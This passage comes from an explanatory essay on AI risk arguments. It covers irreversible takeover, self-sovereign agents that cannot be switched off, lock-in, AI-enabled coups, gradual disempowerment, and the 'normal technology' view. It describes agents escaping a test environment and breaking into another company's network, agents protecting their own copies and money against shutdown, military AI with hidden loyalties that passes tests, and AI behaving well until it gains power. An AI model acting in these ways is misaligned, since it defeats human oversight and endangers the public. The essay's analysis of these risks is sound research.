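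The lectures also explain why a takeover might be hard to reverse even if most people survived it. An AI could recruit human allies and exploit disputes between governments and companies. If a government tried to shut it down, the public might not know whether the AI was out of control or officials were abusing their power, so people who still had the physical means to stop the AI might never agree to use them.

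Christiano wants developers to pause work on better training algorithms until they can protect them. He told Patel that this would take at least a few months and possibly six to twelve. In his lectures he described a pause as "not training GPT-7" and said that AI companies may already lack good enough "brakes". Like Aschenbrenner, he worries about theft, because a rival with a stolen model could carry on while an American company paused. The developer least willing to wait might then make the critical try.

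Constantin notes that Christiano spoke as a private citizen and admitted that few people share his view on a pause. Christiano based his figures on judgement, not a formal model. In the debate with Kokotajlo, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation is 2040. If he is right, developers may have many more years to learn from weaker systems, though they would still face a critical try at the end.

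### Agents that nobody can switch off

People could permanently lose control of some AIs without an AI takeover. In his September 2026 essay *on the loose*, Dean Ball wrote that he expects there to be AI agents that earn money, pay for their own computing and run in so many places that nobody can unplug them all. Ball is OpenAI's head of strategic futures, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. He was writing after OpenAI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into another company's network. OpenAI could have stopped those agents by cutting the power, because they were still running on its machines.

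Ball takes the term "self-sovereign" from *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026), a paper by the computer scientist Dawn Song and colleagues. The paper describes a cycle in which an agent earns money online, uses it to start another copy of itself and adapts its strategy. Such an agent decides for itself what to do and can move between computing providers. Ball says it could protect its money and copies without being conscious or hostile, because losing them could stop it from finishing its task.

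This kind of independence can also come from the networks an agent runs on. In *Sovereign Agents*, Hu and Rong (2026) argue that if an agent runs on decentralised infrastructure that nobody can override, the agent can become impossible to override too. An agent could therefore be impossible to switch off without crossing Yudkowsky's line, long before it was clever enough to defeat a determined government.

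But its need for money is a weakness. Running a large model costs money every day, while an ordinary computer virus uses very little computing. Suppose an agent pays $10 a day for computing and earns $12. If a new copy costs $100 to set up, the agent can afford one after 50 days. If competition cuts its earnings to $9 a day, it will run out of money even if nobody finds it. Ball expects the price of honest online work to fall until it barely covers the agents' costs, and fears that many agents will turn to crime because it pays better.

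An escaped agent that could not improve itself might also weaken over time relative to newer models. It would have to compete with them for work, and the people hunting it would have them too. Agents that could train or steal better versions of themselves would not have this disadvantage.

Ball compares the arrival of these agents to a new species entering an ecosystem. People can kill individual animals and sometimes keep the population small without ever eliminating the species. He considers the arrival inevitable, partly because some well-funded people have told him they plan to release such agents deliberately. Their plans make an attempt likely, but Ball accepts that it is much less certain whether the agents could support themselves in large numbers.

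He opposes a complete ban because it would shut law-abiding agents out of legal work and push them into crime. He wants every agent to have a permanent identifier, and most to be traceable to a human user. Authorities could then freeze the assets of criminal agents and exclude them from legitimate business, while independent agents that obeyed the law could keep trading. He would also make it hard for agents without a responsible human to buy houses or operate machinery.

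*Capitalizing untethered AI agents* (2026) recounts the historian Yuval Noah Harari's question about what the law could do to an AI that has no money to lose and no body to imprison. An agent that pays for its own computing has money to lose, so fines and frozen accounts could affect it. They would work less well on an agent that relied on stolen funds or had spread its savings among many copies. Ball's scheme also needs banks and computing providers to check identifiers that don't yet exist, and he doubts that the United States can build the system.

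## The argument that AI could make power and values permanent

If developers solve the problem that worries Yudkowsky, AI will do what its owners want, and some owners will want to stay in charge. Earlier rulers who wanted to keep their society from changing had to rely on people, who aged, changed their minds, rebelled or lost wars. AI could free a ruler from relying on them. The result could be *lock-in*, a state in which some feature of the world will very probably persist for a very long time. That feature might be who holds power, what the laws are or what nearly everyone believes is right.

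Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman set out the technical case in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023). They define AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person. Their argument doesn't depend on superintelligence, so lock-in might become possible before superintelligence arrives.

### What counts as lock-in

Finnveden and colleagues define lock-in as a drop in uncertainty about how some important feature of a civilisation will turn out in the long run. They imagine an observer who has watched millions of civilisations like ours. This observer could not predict the outcome before a lock-in, but afterwards only a few outcomes still have a real chance. Examples include human extinction and the moment when independent groups leave for distant parts of space and nobody can ever coordinate them again.

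In *The Precipice*, Ord describes lock-in as the point when key aspects of a civilisation's future become almost impossible to change. Finnveden and colleagues avoid this wording because it depends on who would make the change. If a founder hands the police and army to AI guardians designed to dislike reform, the guardians could rewrite the law but never will. The definition based on uncertainty covers this case. It also covers a thoughtful society that is open to new arguments but has reflected for so long that it is unlikely to change its mind. The researchers accept that treating these cases alike is a drawback.

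Lock-in can be good or bad. Many people would like to make basic human rights permanent, and a society may need some stability to prevent a worse lock-in later. An institution could resist all change except through processes that people endorse, such as a vote or a long moral debate, but a tyrant could use much the same technology without allowing those processes.

### What ended earlier regimes

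Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years, until Germany lost the Second World War. The Aztec empire lasted about a century before the Spanish and their local allies conquered it. Foreigners can also weaken a regime without invading. Finnveden and colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who argues that Soviet party members lost faith in communism because people in freer countries were obviously richer and happier.

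Rulers also die, and their successors may have different ideas. Caplan considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But the researcher Anders Sandberg estimates that if nobody aged, the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer. Most dictators evidently lose power for reasons other than old age, so a cure for ageing would not be enough to make a regime permanent.

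Even without a change of ruler, a society's values can drift as its technology changes. Farming brought large groups of people together and probably made them more accepting of hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. Finally, subjects revolt. A coup usually needs soldiers who will take part or at least stand aside.

Finnveden and colleagues argue that AI could remove these causes, so the fall of every past regime is weak evidence about the future. But AI would have to remove nearly all of them. Nazi Germany would still have fallen in 1945 if Hitler had been ageless and every German loyal, because the Allies defeated it in war.

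### Storing a goal without errors

A regime that wants to keep its goals must first remember them exactly. Writing made this easier, but nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they think of a technology they never imagined. A stored AI could answer such questions, especially if it had spent years asking the founders how to apply their rules to difficult cases. If scientists learn to copy a human brain into a computer, the founders themselves could answer.

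Computer files decay too, but *digital error correction* can repair them. The simplest method is to keep several copies, compare them regularly and go with the majority. Suppose each copy of one binary digit, a 0 or a 1, has a 1% chance of flipping in a year, independently of the others. With three copies, the majority is wrong only if at least two flip:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

With three copies, the chance of an error is about 1 in 3,400 a year, compared with 1 in 100 for a single copy. Five copies reduce it to about 1 in 100,000 and seven to about 1 in 3 million. Each extra pair of copies cuts the error rate by a factor of 25 to 30, so a few more copies make errors very rare. If a machine corrects the faulty copies every year, 15 copies would preserve the digit for a billion years with a 0.06% chance of an error. A whole mind contains far more digits and would need more copies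 or a better error-correcting code, but the same principle applies.

The calculation holds only if the copies fail independently. If a hundred copies were in the same building, and a fire had a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying them all in a year, the yearly risk of losing every copy would be at least 1 in 10,000. Finnveden and colleagues would therefore spread the copies across the Earth and eventually across space, so that only a worldwide disaster or a deliberate attack could destroy them all.

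### AI staff that carry the goal out

Even a perfectly stored constitution has no effect unless someone enforces it. *Persistent Path-Dependence*, a 2025 paper by the philosopher William MacAskill published by the research organisation Forethought, describes how rulers could use AI to do this. They would train an AGI to understand the constitution and to want to enforce it. They would then build every police and military AI to obey the constitution and to block attempts to build AIs that would not. Because those AIs would keep learning, the rulers would regularly reload the original AGI to check that the others still obeyed the constitution. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the American constitution, instead of asking the Supreme Court.

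This argument assumes that developers can align AI. Finnveden and colleagues think lock-in requires solving only an easier version of the alignment problem, because human-level AI would be enough. A regime without serious rivals could also use slow and expensive methods, and it might accept an AI whose values were merely close to its own. If nobody solves even this version in time, the researchers don't expect ordinary politics to continue and think misaligned AI would more likely end up ruling the world.

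It is harder to tell whether an aligned AI would stay aligned. If its goals sat in a separate file, a regime could protect the file with error correction and let the rest of the AI learn freely. But human values seem to be spread across many habits, intuitions and ways of thinking, and new experience can shift them. If an AI's values are similar, learning could change them even if every digit were copied correctly.

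Finnveden and colleagues suggest ways to contain this drift:

- The regime could often reset its AIs to an earlier, well-tested state.
- AIs that had learned little could supervise those that had learned a lot.
- For important decisions, many fresh copies of the original AI could hear the arguments in different orders and then vote.
- If some argument kept changing the AIs' minds, the regime could forbid them to consider it, and in the extreme it could halt philosophy or all technological progress.

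Voting among copies protects an AI's values less well than it protects stored digits. A cosmic ray that flips a digit in one copy leaves the others unchanged, but an argument that converts one copy of an AI may convert them all. Resetting the AIs and banning new ideas work better against persuasion, but a regime whose AIs kept forgetting what they had learned and could not consider new ideas would struggle against a rival whose AIs could think freely. The strongest protections against drift are therefore safest for a regime that no longer faces serious rivals.

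Finnveden and colleagues consider this the less certain part of their case. They know of no convincing objection to complete stability, but they can't rule out every source of drift.

### A power that nobody can overthrow

The last step concerns a "dominant institution", one with no serious military or economic rival, such as a world government or a single victorious country. Finnveden and colleagues argue that such an institution could stay dominant for as long as it wanted. A volcanic eruption that blocked out the sun would starve people, but AIs could run on nuclear power or stored energy until the sky cleared. A strike would not hurt a government whose AIs produced everything it needed. Revolt would require people to organise, and the institution could assign an AI to watch each of them.

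Such surveillance would have been far too expensive in 2022. By one rough estimate, renting enough computing power to match a human brain then cost about $10 an hour, or $88,000 for a year of constant watching. Watching eight billion people would have cost about $700 trillion a year, several times world output. But the price of computing has fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 in a decade. If it fell a hundredfold from its 2022 level, the cost would be $7 trillion a year, which a much richer world could easily afford.

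A dominant institution might keep its power even if it let people live and speak freely, as long as nobody built a rival army or a weapon able to destroy it, or left for a part of space outside its control. The three researchers are least sure that it could withstand hacking, since a single flaw might bring down a highly centralised system.

They conclude mainly what AI would make possible and say little about how likely anyone is to do it. They are most confident that a society could remain stable on Earth for millions of years, because it could do so by giving up progress altogether. They think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years, barring an encounter with aliens. They don't claim that lock-in would be feasible as soon as AGI exists. They also accept that almost nobody may want to build an institution whose goals its founders could never change.

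### Taking power without supporters

People who try to seize power usually need help from others, who can refuse. A general who orders soldiers to fire on a crowd, for example, needs them to obey. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could remove this check, even in an established democracy.

A head of state might replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey no one else. This could look like ordinary modernisation, and might save each department money, until so few people held important posts that their refusal to obey no longer mattered. The head of an AI company might instead build a hidden loyalty into systems the company sells to the army. Military robots could pass every test and then follow the company's orders on the day of a coup. If AI systems did most of the work of training their successors, they could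 also pass this loyalty on.

A small group could also keep the best AI for itself. A few officials with sole access to thousands of AI systems with superhuman skill in strategy, hacking and weapons design could gain a huge advantage over everyone else in government, who would have only human advisers. Davidson and his co-authors propose that outsiders audit AI systems for hidden loyalties, that armies buy from several independent suppliers and that no small group have exclusive use of the most capable models.

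All of these coups require AI that can reliably do the jobs of soldiers and officials, and a country that gives it those jobs without adequate safeguards. Armies may be slow to do so. A successful coup would also give the plotters only one country, so it would not by itself create the dominant institution that Finnveden and colleagues describe. But it could help create one, because a coup leader in the country with the best AI could direct its whole economy towards gaining power over the rest of the world.

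### Outgrowing the rest of the world

In his 2025 Forethought essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, Davidson considers how a country might gain that power without a war, though he says he holds his conclusions lightly. If two economies grow at the same steady percentage rate, their relative sizes never change. But AGI might let a country turn its output into more AI workers and robots, which would produce more output, and so on. The larger economy would then grow at a faster rate than the smaller one.

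In the simplest version of his model, an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size. Output at time *t* is then

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*)

where *Y*₀ is output at the start and *k* sets the speed. Suppose one group of countries begins with 60% of world output and the others with 40%, and the two groups neither trade nor copy each other. By the time the larger group has grown tenfold, the smaller has grown only two and a half times, and the larger has 86% of the total. When the larger has grown a hundredfold, it has 98%.

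A country or group of allies can win this way only if it starts with more than half of world output, since otherwise everyone else could trade together and outgrow it. The United States has about a quarter, and together with its allies it already has more than half. Davidson thinks a lead in AI could raise the US share to around 70%, if the country gained as much as Britain did during the industrial revolution.

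Davidson takes most seriously the objection that followers can copy the leader. Scientific discovery is slow and expensive, but a rival can buy a robot and take it apart. American companies would also have strong reasons to sell their AI abroad, because most of the world's workers and factories are there. If an American AI taught a German factory to build better robots, the robots would be in Germany. Davidson concludes that a leader could probably outgrow the rest of the world only with a large and well-coordinated effort to stop this spread. He thinks this effort would most likely come from an American-led alliance trying to outgrow authoritarian countries, or from a small group that had already staged a coup.

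Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth very much. If they are right, a modest lead would stay modest. Even on his assumptions, the leader's advantage might not last, because technology must eventually reach its limits and the followers would then catch up.

### Being first into space

Settling space could make such a temporary lead permanent. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so nearly all of it could be captured only in space. In one of Davidson's examples, the United States temporarily has 90% of world output and uses that lead to claim 90% of the solar system's resources. By the time other countries matched its technology, most of those resources would already be taken.

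The United States already has a large lead in reaching space. According to the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Outsourcing the final frontier* (2026), the American company SpaceX launches nearly 80% of all payload sent there. In November 2026, Davidson and the researcher Avi Parrack discussed on Forethought's podcast how SpaceX's new rocket, Starship, could give the United States about 99% of the world's launch capacity. The first country to build industry in space could occupy the best orbits, learn from its mistakes sooner and make new equipment there instead of launching it from Earth. Rivals locked out of space could respond by jamming or hacking satellites, firing lasers from the ground or striking launch sites. Davidson and Parrack also discussed whether dominance in space could break nuclear deterrence. Parrack expects the United States to build that capability but refrain from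 using it.

MacAskill extends the argument to other stars. He estimates that minutes or hours of the Sun's total output would be enough to send small, very fast spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies, each carrying an AGI and tiny robots to build an industrial base. If the first to arrive could keep what they found, the groups with the most power when the spacecraft left might keep that power permanently. Auctioning star systems would favour whoever was richest at the time of the auction. MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse therefore want governments to start early on rules for dividing up space.

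Arriving first settles ownership only if defenders can hold what they have. Beren Millidge argues in *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant* (2025) that they could in a war between galaxies, under known physics. Attackers in the Andromeda galaxy would see a target in the Milky Way as it was 2.5 million years ago, and their laser would take another 2.5 million years to reach it. The laser could hit a star, whose path is predictable, but would almost certainly miss a settlement that moved at random. A projectile could steer towards the settlement, but the defenders might see it coming for thousands of years and would only have to nudge it off course. An invading fleet would have to slow down, and the exhaust from braking would reveal it.

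Millidge, who is not a physicist, makes exceptions for attackers driven by hatred and for young civilisations that have not yet spread out. His reasoning also depends on enormous distances, whereas MacAskill's claim concerns star systems within a galaxy. The nearest star to the Sun is about four light years away, so an attacker there would have information eight or nine years out of date, rather than five million years. Defenders may still have the advantage at that range, but Millidge's argument doesn't establish that they do.

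### How a short hold on power could become a long one

Critics of attempts to improve the distant future often say that the effects of present actions will fade over time, unless those actions cause or prevent extinction. MacAskill replies that extinction is less of an exception than it seems. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation. Even if none did, he gives about even odds that aliens would one day settle this part of space. Preventing extinction would then mostly change who lives here, and anyone who thinks that matters already believes that events this century can affect the quality of the distant future.

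He compares history to a spinning roulette wheel, where nobody can say which slot the ball will land in, but it always settles in one. He prefers the term *path dependence*, meaning that later outcomes depend on how earlier events happened to go, because he sees no sharp line between lock-in and strong path dependence.

A regime could become permanent in stages. MacAskill imagines a world government whose leaders can at first secure their power for only ten years. They use those years to secure another 20, then use those 20 to secure another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The point of no return could therefore come well before anyone has the technology for permanent control, since a group might need only enough power to be the one that develops that technology.

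Longer terms alone would not make power permanent. If the leaders had a 10% chance of losing power in every term, they would have a 35% chance of surviving ten terms, or about 10,000 years, and would almost certainly fall eventually. If they halved that risk each term, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, their chance of keeping power forever would be about 81%. MacAskill's argument therefore depends on security improving faster than new threats appear. He expects this because AI would remove old threats one by one and there would eventually be no disruptive technologies left to invent.

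MacAskill estimates that the events of this century will reduce the variance in the future's value by about a third. Variance measures how widely the possible futures differ in value, so he expects these events to settle a good deal but leave most of the uncertainty. He attributes most of the reduction to causes other than extinction or an AI takeover. The estimate is his personal judgement, and he says he is not confident that any of the events behind it will happen.

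### Rivals and changes of mind

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, has argued that this may be the most important century in history. In a follow-up, *Weak point in “most important century”* (2021), he named lock-in as one of the two weakest parts of his case. He agrees that technology could eliminate death, unrest and natural disasters as causes of change, but he doubts it would eliminate competition between societies. A government could control its own people completely and still face attack from another government.

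Competition might end if one country won outright, if the great powers agreed to divide up space, or if settlements were easy to defend. If competition continued, the future might still be predictable and bleak, because the most aggressive and hardest-working digital beings could spread across the galaxy and crowd out everyone else without any ruler having chosen that outcome. Karnofsky's third possibility is that the future stays open, perhaps because people deliberately protected it from the other two. He thinks a century that decided among the three would be extraordinarily important even if the future stayed open. He also thinks most of his case would hold without lock-in, because people would still have only one chance to shape the move from a world run by humans to one run by something very different.

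Later generations might also reject what their predecessors tried to make permanent, but MacAskill fears that they would not want to. Most new minds will probably be AIs, whose makers choose their preferences, and parents may one day be able to choose their children's values as well. A dictator could then rule a population that sincerely approved of the regime and needed no watching. Even without a dictator, each generation could make the next agree with it, which would end one of the main ways moral views have improved. But this requires the same precise and lasting control over a mind's values that Finnveden and colleagues can't guarantee.

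Lock-in may still become more likely over time, because a free society could lock itself in during any year and might then never be able to undo it. If a free society had a 0.1% chance of locking itself in each year, it would have a 63% chance of doing so within a thousand years. If it halved the yearly chance every century, the total chance would never rise above about 18%. But Finnveden and colleagues point out that a society that made lock-in permanently unlikely would have made at least one feature of its future stable.

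## The argument that control may be lost gradually

People might lose control of their future even if no one plots a coup and no AI resists correction. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this could happen as companies, governments and individuals hand one task after another to AI, each for sensible reasons. The process needs no sudden jump in AI's abilities, and every AI involved might do exactly what its user asked.

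### Why institutions serve people

People steer economies and governments deliberately when they vote, go on strike or choose what to buy. They also have influence simply because these systems can't run without them. Kulveit and colleagues think this second kind matters more, and that people overlook it because nobody has seen a society without it.

Companies make what people want because people can pay for it, and most people get their money from work. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and by the paper's figures, workers have received about 60% of GDP for over a century. If AI did most of the work, wages would shrink as a share of the economy and companies would have less reason to make what people want. In the milder version, people live comfortably on dividends or state payments while most economic activity has little to do with them. In the harsher version,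 AI businesses outbid people for land and energy until they struggle to afford necessities.

Governments, too, have needed their citizens to pay taxes, serve in the army and staff the offices. Rulers had a reason to fund schools and extend political rights because they needed skilled workers and willing soldiers. A *rentier state*, which gets most of its income from sources such as oil, depends less on its taxpayers and can ignore them more easily. Kulveit and colleagues fear that a government funded by taxes on AI profits would behave similarly, especially if AI had also replaced the police and soldiers who might refuse the government's orders.

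The argument about culture is similar. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so a belief that ruined its followers tended to die out with them. If AIs wrote, recommended and repeated most ideas, a harmful one could spread without human believers. Kulveit and colleagues give an early example. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot produced a moody, sometimes hostile character called Sydney. Posts and news stories about Sydney entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting could make models from other companies behave similarly. The harm was small, and people did most of the spreading, so the case is only a hint of what a culture run by machines might be like.

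### How one system weakens the others

If the economy stopped serving people, voters could tell the government to tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. But citizens would then depend for money on a state that no longer depended on them. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because the economic problem becomes a political one. Similarly, a law against manipulative AI-written media would give officials more power over what voters read.

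Companies that profit from AI can also use the money to influence politics and culture, as the tobacco industry did for decades. If they win looser rules, they earn more and can spend more on gaining influence.

Competition makes it hard to keep humans in charge of decisions. A company whose managers review every decision may lose business to one whose AI decides in seconds, and a government may similarly fear falling behind a rival state. Someone who understands the danger may still give AI more control, because refusing alone puts them at a disadvantage and doesn't stop anyone else.

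People could begin to lose control before AI replaces anybody. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that people will probably first compete with teams of people and AI assistants. If those teams win because they work faster, but the assistants pull the work away from the values of the people on the team, much important work could drift from human values.

### Why the whole is harder to undo than the steps

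Suppose a benefits office has 100 caseworkers and replaces ten of them with AI every year. A new caseworker needs a year's training from an experienced one, who can train only one person at a time. The office could reverse any one of the first nine cuts within a year. But rebuilding from ten caseworkers to 100 would take four years, as the staff grew to 20, 40, 80 and then 100, and after the tenth cut nobody would be left to train new caseworkers.

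The office could still hire from a neighbouring town if that town had kept its own caseworkers. One organisation can nearly always find the people it needs elsewhere, unless every other organisation has made the same cuts.

*Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) warns that cutting junior posts threatens the supply of future experts, and the loss may not show for years because the senior staff are still at work. Kulveit and colleagues point out that the mere expectation of automation can have the same effect, since few students will train for a job they think AI will soon take.

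Organisations also rebuild themselves around the AI. Shu and Wei (2026), in *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility*, describe managers who redesign their software to expect machine-written inputs, cut staff and let the procedures for unusual cases lapse. They express the effect as

*m*(*t* + 1) = *m*(*t*) + *δs*(*t*)

where *m* is how well the rest of the organisation fits the AI, *s* is the share of tasks the AI does, and *δ* is a positive number that sets the speed. A better fit makes it more attractive to give the AI the next task, which raises *s*, and so going back becomes more expensive each time. Shu and Wei have not measured *δ* in any real organisation, so the equation describes a mechanism without showing how strong it is. AI could also make some reversals cheaper, for example by training the new caseworkers itself.

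People who make this argument expect each extension of the AI's role to look reasonable. The AI might start by making recommendations, then carry out low-risk ones, then deal with exceptions. Each stage saves a measurable amount of money, but the loss of control is too diffuse to show up in anyone's budget. An official may still have to approve each decision, but has only formal authority if hundreds arrive every hour and there is no time to check them.

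### American companies and Chinese models

A recent American dispute shows how hard it can be to measure dependence of this kind. On 20 November 2026, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairmen of the US House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China, published a report on American companies' growing use of Chinese *open-weight* models (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). Developers of such models publish the weights, so any company can download, adapt and run them.

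The chairmen compare the models with telecoms equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. Another House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairmen warn that AI is following the same pattern, but they estimate that replacing models that have spread into other products "can take months of work". Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, nevertheless takes the report to mean that removing Chinese models would likewise take years and cost billions.

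The companies' evidence is milder still. The food delivery company DoorDash told the committees it would need six months to replace one Chinese model inside a larger system, but could switch most of its other uses to different models almost immediately, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Finding the models may be harder than replacing them. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its flagship model on one from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and the public learned of this only when an independent developer recognised the underlying model.

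Garbarino and Moolenaar have reasons to stress the cost of removal. They want Washington to support American open-weight models and keep Chinese ones out of federal contract work, and early action looks more urgent if later action would be very expensive. They had also taken a position before gathering most of their evidence. The House Select Committee on China's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere* (2026), which opened the inquiry in April, already called the two companies' choices a threat to critical infrastructure. The committees also consulted leading AI developers, and American developers compete with the Chinese models. DoorDash, however, had reason to play down its dependence.

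An open-weight model can reduce dependence on a supplier, since a downloaded copy keeps working if its developer changes the terms for newer versions. Quartz (2026) quotes the chairmen acknowledging that companies may choose these models partly to avoid relying on a few proprietary providers.

All of these estimates concern replacing one AI model with another, which would leave a company as dependent on AI as before. Going back to human staff would be a much larger job. The rental company Airbnb uses a Chinese model to summarise about 250,000 customer support cases and calls a day. If one person could write 100 summaries a day, Airbnb would need about 2,500 people to do the same work.

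### A window without a date

If people lose control gradually, nobody can identify the day when the loss became irreversible. Kulveit and colleagues treat the tipping points beyond which people could no longer recover their influence as an open research question. They suggest tracking AI's share of GDP, the proportion of major company decisions it makes, and how much popular media it creates. These figures could reveal growing dependence. But Sienicki and Sienicki make clear that dependence alone does not prove the loss is permanent, because people may still have a realistic way to restore their influence.

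The usual signs of prosperity could be misleading. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise while AI takes over the first tasks, then collapse before it takes over the last. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) finds that steady progress in AI can have sudden effects on employment. Where companies mix people and machines, the human share of the work shrinks gradually. But if some companies use only people and others only machines, a small improvement in AI can make the machine companies cheaper and drive all the human-only companies out of business at once.

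The chance to prevent a gradual loss of control could end well before superintelligence, because AI only has to be cheaper or more useful than most workers and officials. It could also last long afterwards if people kept control of the important decisions. Kulveit and colleagues quote the researcher Andrew Critch's guess that there is a 50% chance humanity will gradually cede control to AGI in a way that leads to extinction, most likely between 2030 and 2040. The guess in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* is that such risks are about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. Neither guess comes from a testable model, and a ten-year range is of little use to a government that must decide what to do this year.

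### Whether owners and voters could keep control

If AI makes the world much richer, people could share in the wealth by owning stock in AI companies or voting to tax their profits. Kulveit and colleagues accept that this might keep people comfortable, but doubt that people would stay in charge. They cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, who were wealthy when the industrial revolution began but still lost power to entrepreneurs. Shareholders might also depend on AI to understand what their own companies were doing.

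In a comment on Kulveit's post announcing the paper, Matthew Barnett pointed out that few people now regret the aristocracy's peaceful decline, and asked whether a peaceful human decline might also be good. But the aristocrats lost power to other people, in a society that still needed human workers and soldiers. Humans who lost power to AI could not count on that protection.

Taxation is a stronger answer, because a government could set it up while it still depends on its citizens. *Position* (2026) argues for a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models process, and says that governments must pass it before they lose the incentive to look after people who no longer fund them. Norway is an encouraging precedent, since it was an established democracy when it found oil and has remained one. But Norway still needed soldiers and officials after it found oil, whereas AI might make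 them unnecessary.

### Whether aligned AI could warn people

An AI that served people's interests could tell them that they were losing influence and help them regain it. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests that people could respond to such problems as they emerge, whereas a coup or an AI takeover may become apparent only when it is too late. It adds that handing decisions to aligned AI might be an improvement, since humans can be selfish, closed-minded and incompetent. A comment on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* claims that *corrigible* AI, which accepts correction, would solve the problem of gradual disempowerment.

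A warning helps only if people can act on it together. An honest AI could tell a newspaper editor that automated writing was weakening public debate, but the editor might still automate to avoid bankruptcy. An AI perfectly aligned with a company could also help it lobby against rules that would protect everyone else. Corrigibility would keep it technically possible to change course, but someone with authority over the AI would still have to want to do so. Even so, early warnings from AI could make it much easier for people to agree on rules while they still had the power to enforce them.

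### Whether this time is different

Looms, tractors and computers replaced human work, and people remained in control. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could be different, because those machines took over narrow tasks and left people to do the rest. A calculator does the arithmetic, but someone still has to know which sum to do. If AI can do both, displaced workers may have no better job to move to. This argument depends on AI coming to do nearly everything people do at work, because even a few essential human jobs would give the people who held them some bargaining power.

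People also resist disempowerment. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe the feedback that speeds up disempowerment but neglect the feedback that would slow it. English textile workers, the Luddites, smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers broke threshing machines in the 1830s. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 and demanded protection from AI. Jedlička thinks today's threatened workers may be better able to organise because many are highly skilled.

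Jedlička's objection makes a smooth, unopposed loss of control less likely, but the opposition might still fail. The Luddites did not stop the power loom, and a strike works only while the employer needs the strikers. Jedlička himself accepts that the early revolts often had little lasting effect, and he expects that people whose livelihoods depended on AI would defend it.

He also expects countries to adopt AI at different speeds, and Europe's labour protections may soften the shock there. Some societies would then still have skills and institutions that others had lost, and a country that regretted its choices could learn from those societies or hire their experts. Kulveit and colleagues worry that the cautious countries would fall behind economically, so the most powerful states would be those whose people had the least control.

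## The argument that most AI harms can be corrected

Some sceptics expect AI to spread slowly enough for people to correct its faults as they appear. Others accept that certain losses would be permanent, but doubt that the years before superintelligence matter more than all later ones.

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025) that AI will change society slowly. They call AI "normal" because they consider it similar to electricity or the internet, which changed society enormously but remained under human control.

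They distinguish inventing an AI method from turning it into a product, and both from the slow process of people and organisations learning to use it. A laboratory breakthrough speeds up only the invention. Electricity did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, because factory owners first had to rearrange their buildings around production lines and change how they hired and trained workers.

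Adoption is even slower where mistakes are dangerous. The health software company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of sepsis cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was partly detecting what doctors already suspected. Hospitals could survive this failure because they still had doctors who could diagnose sepsis themselves.

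Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish an AI's ability from its power, which they define as being able to change its surroundings. They accept that AI's abilities may grow without limit, but think people can decide how much power to give it. A company might let an AI propose any payment but send only small ones, and hold each of those for a day so that a clerk could cancel it. Even an AI that was brilliant at finance would then be unable to empty the account. Other controls include audits, automatic cut-offs and giving each system access only to what its task requires.

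Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to give an AI more power after it has behaved well with less. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible stole them, its owner would shut it down long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. Yudkowsky would answer that a cleverer robot would behave well until it had the factory. Narayanan and Kapoor treat such deception as an engineering problem, because developers can examine a model's internals and use other AIs to catch it. Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree in much the same way about what people can learn from weaker systems.

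Competition might also push companies to hand power to AI too early, as Kulveit and colleagues fear. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that badly controlled AI makes too many errors to be profitable. Among self-driving car companies, for example, the cautious Waymo became the leader, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its unit. But they concede that neither the market nor regulators worked as well for social media, where it is hard to trace a harm to a particular product. A gradual loss of human influence would be at least as hard to trace. They also leave military AI out of their analysis, so their argument offers little reassurance about a coup by AI-run forces.

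### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to focus on *resilience*, the ability to limit harm and recover from it. For example, a government could protect whistleblowers, require developers to report accidents, and help software companies find and fix flaws before criminals exploit them. These measures would be useful whether or not superintelligence is near.

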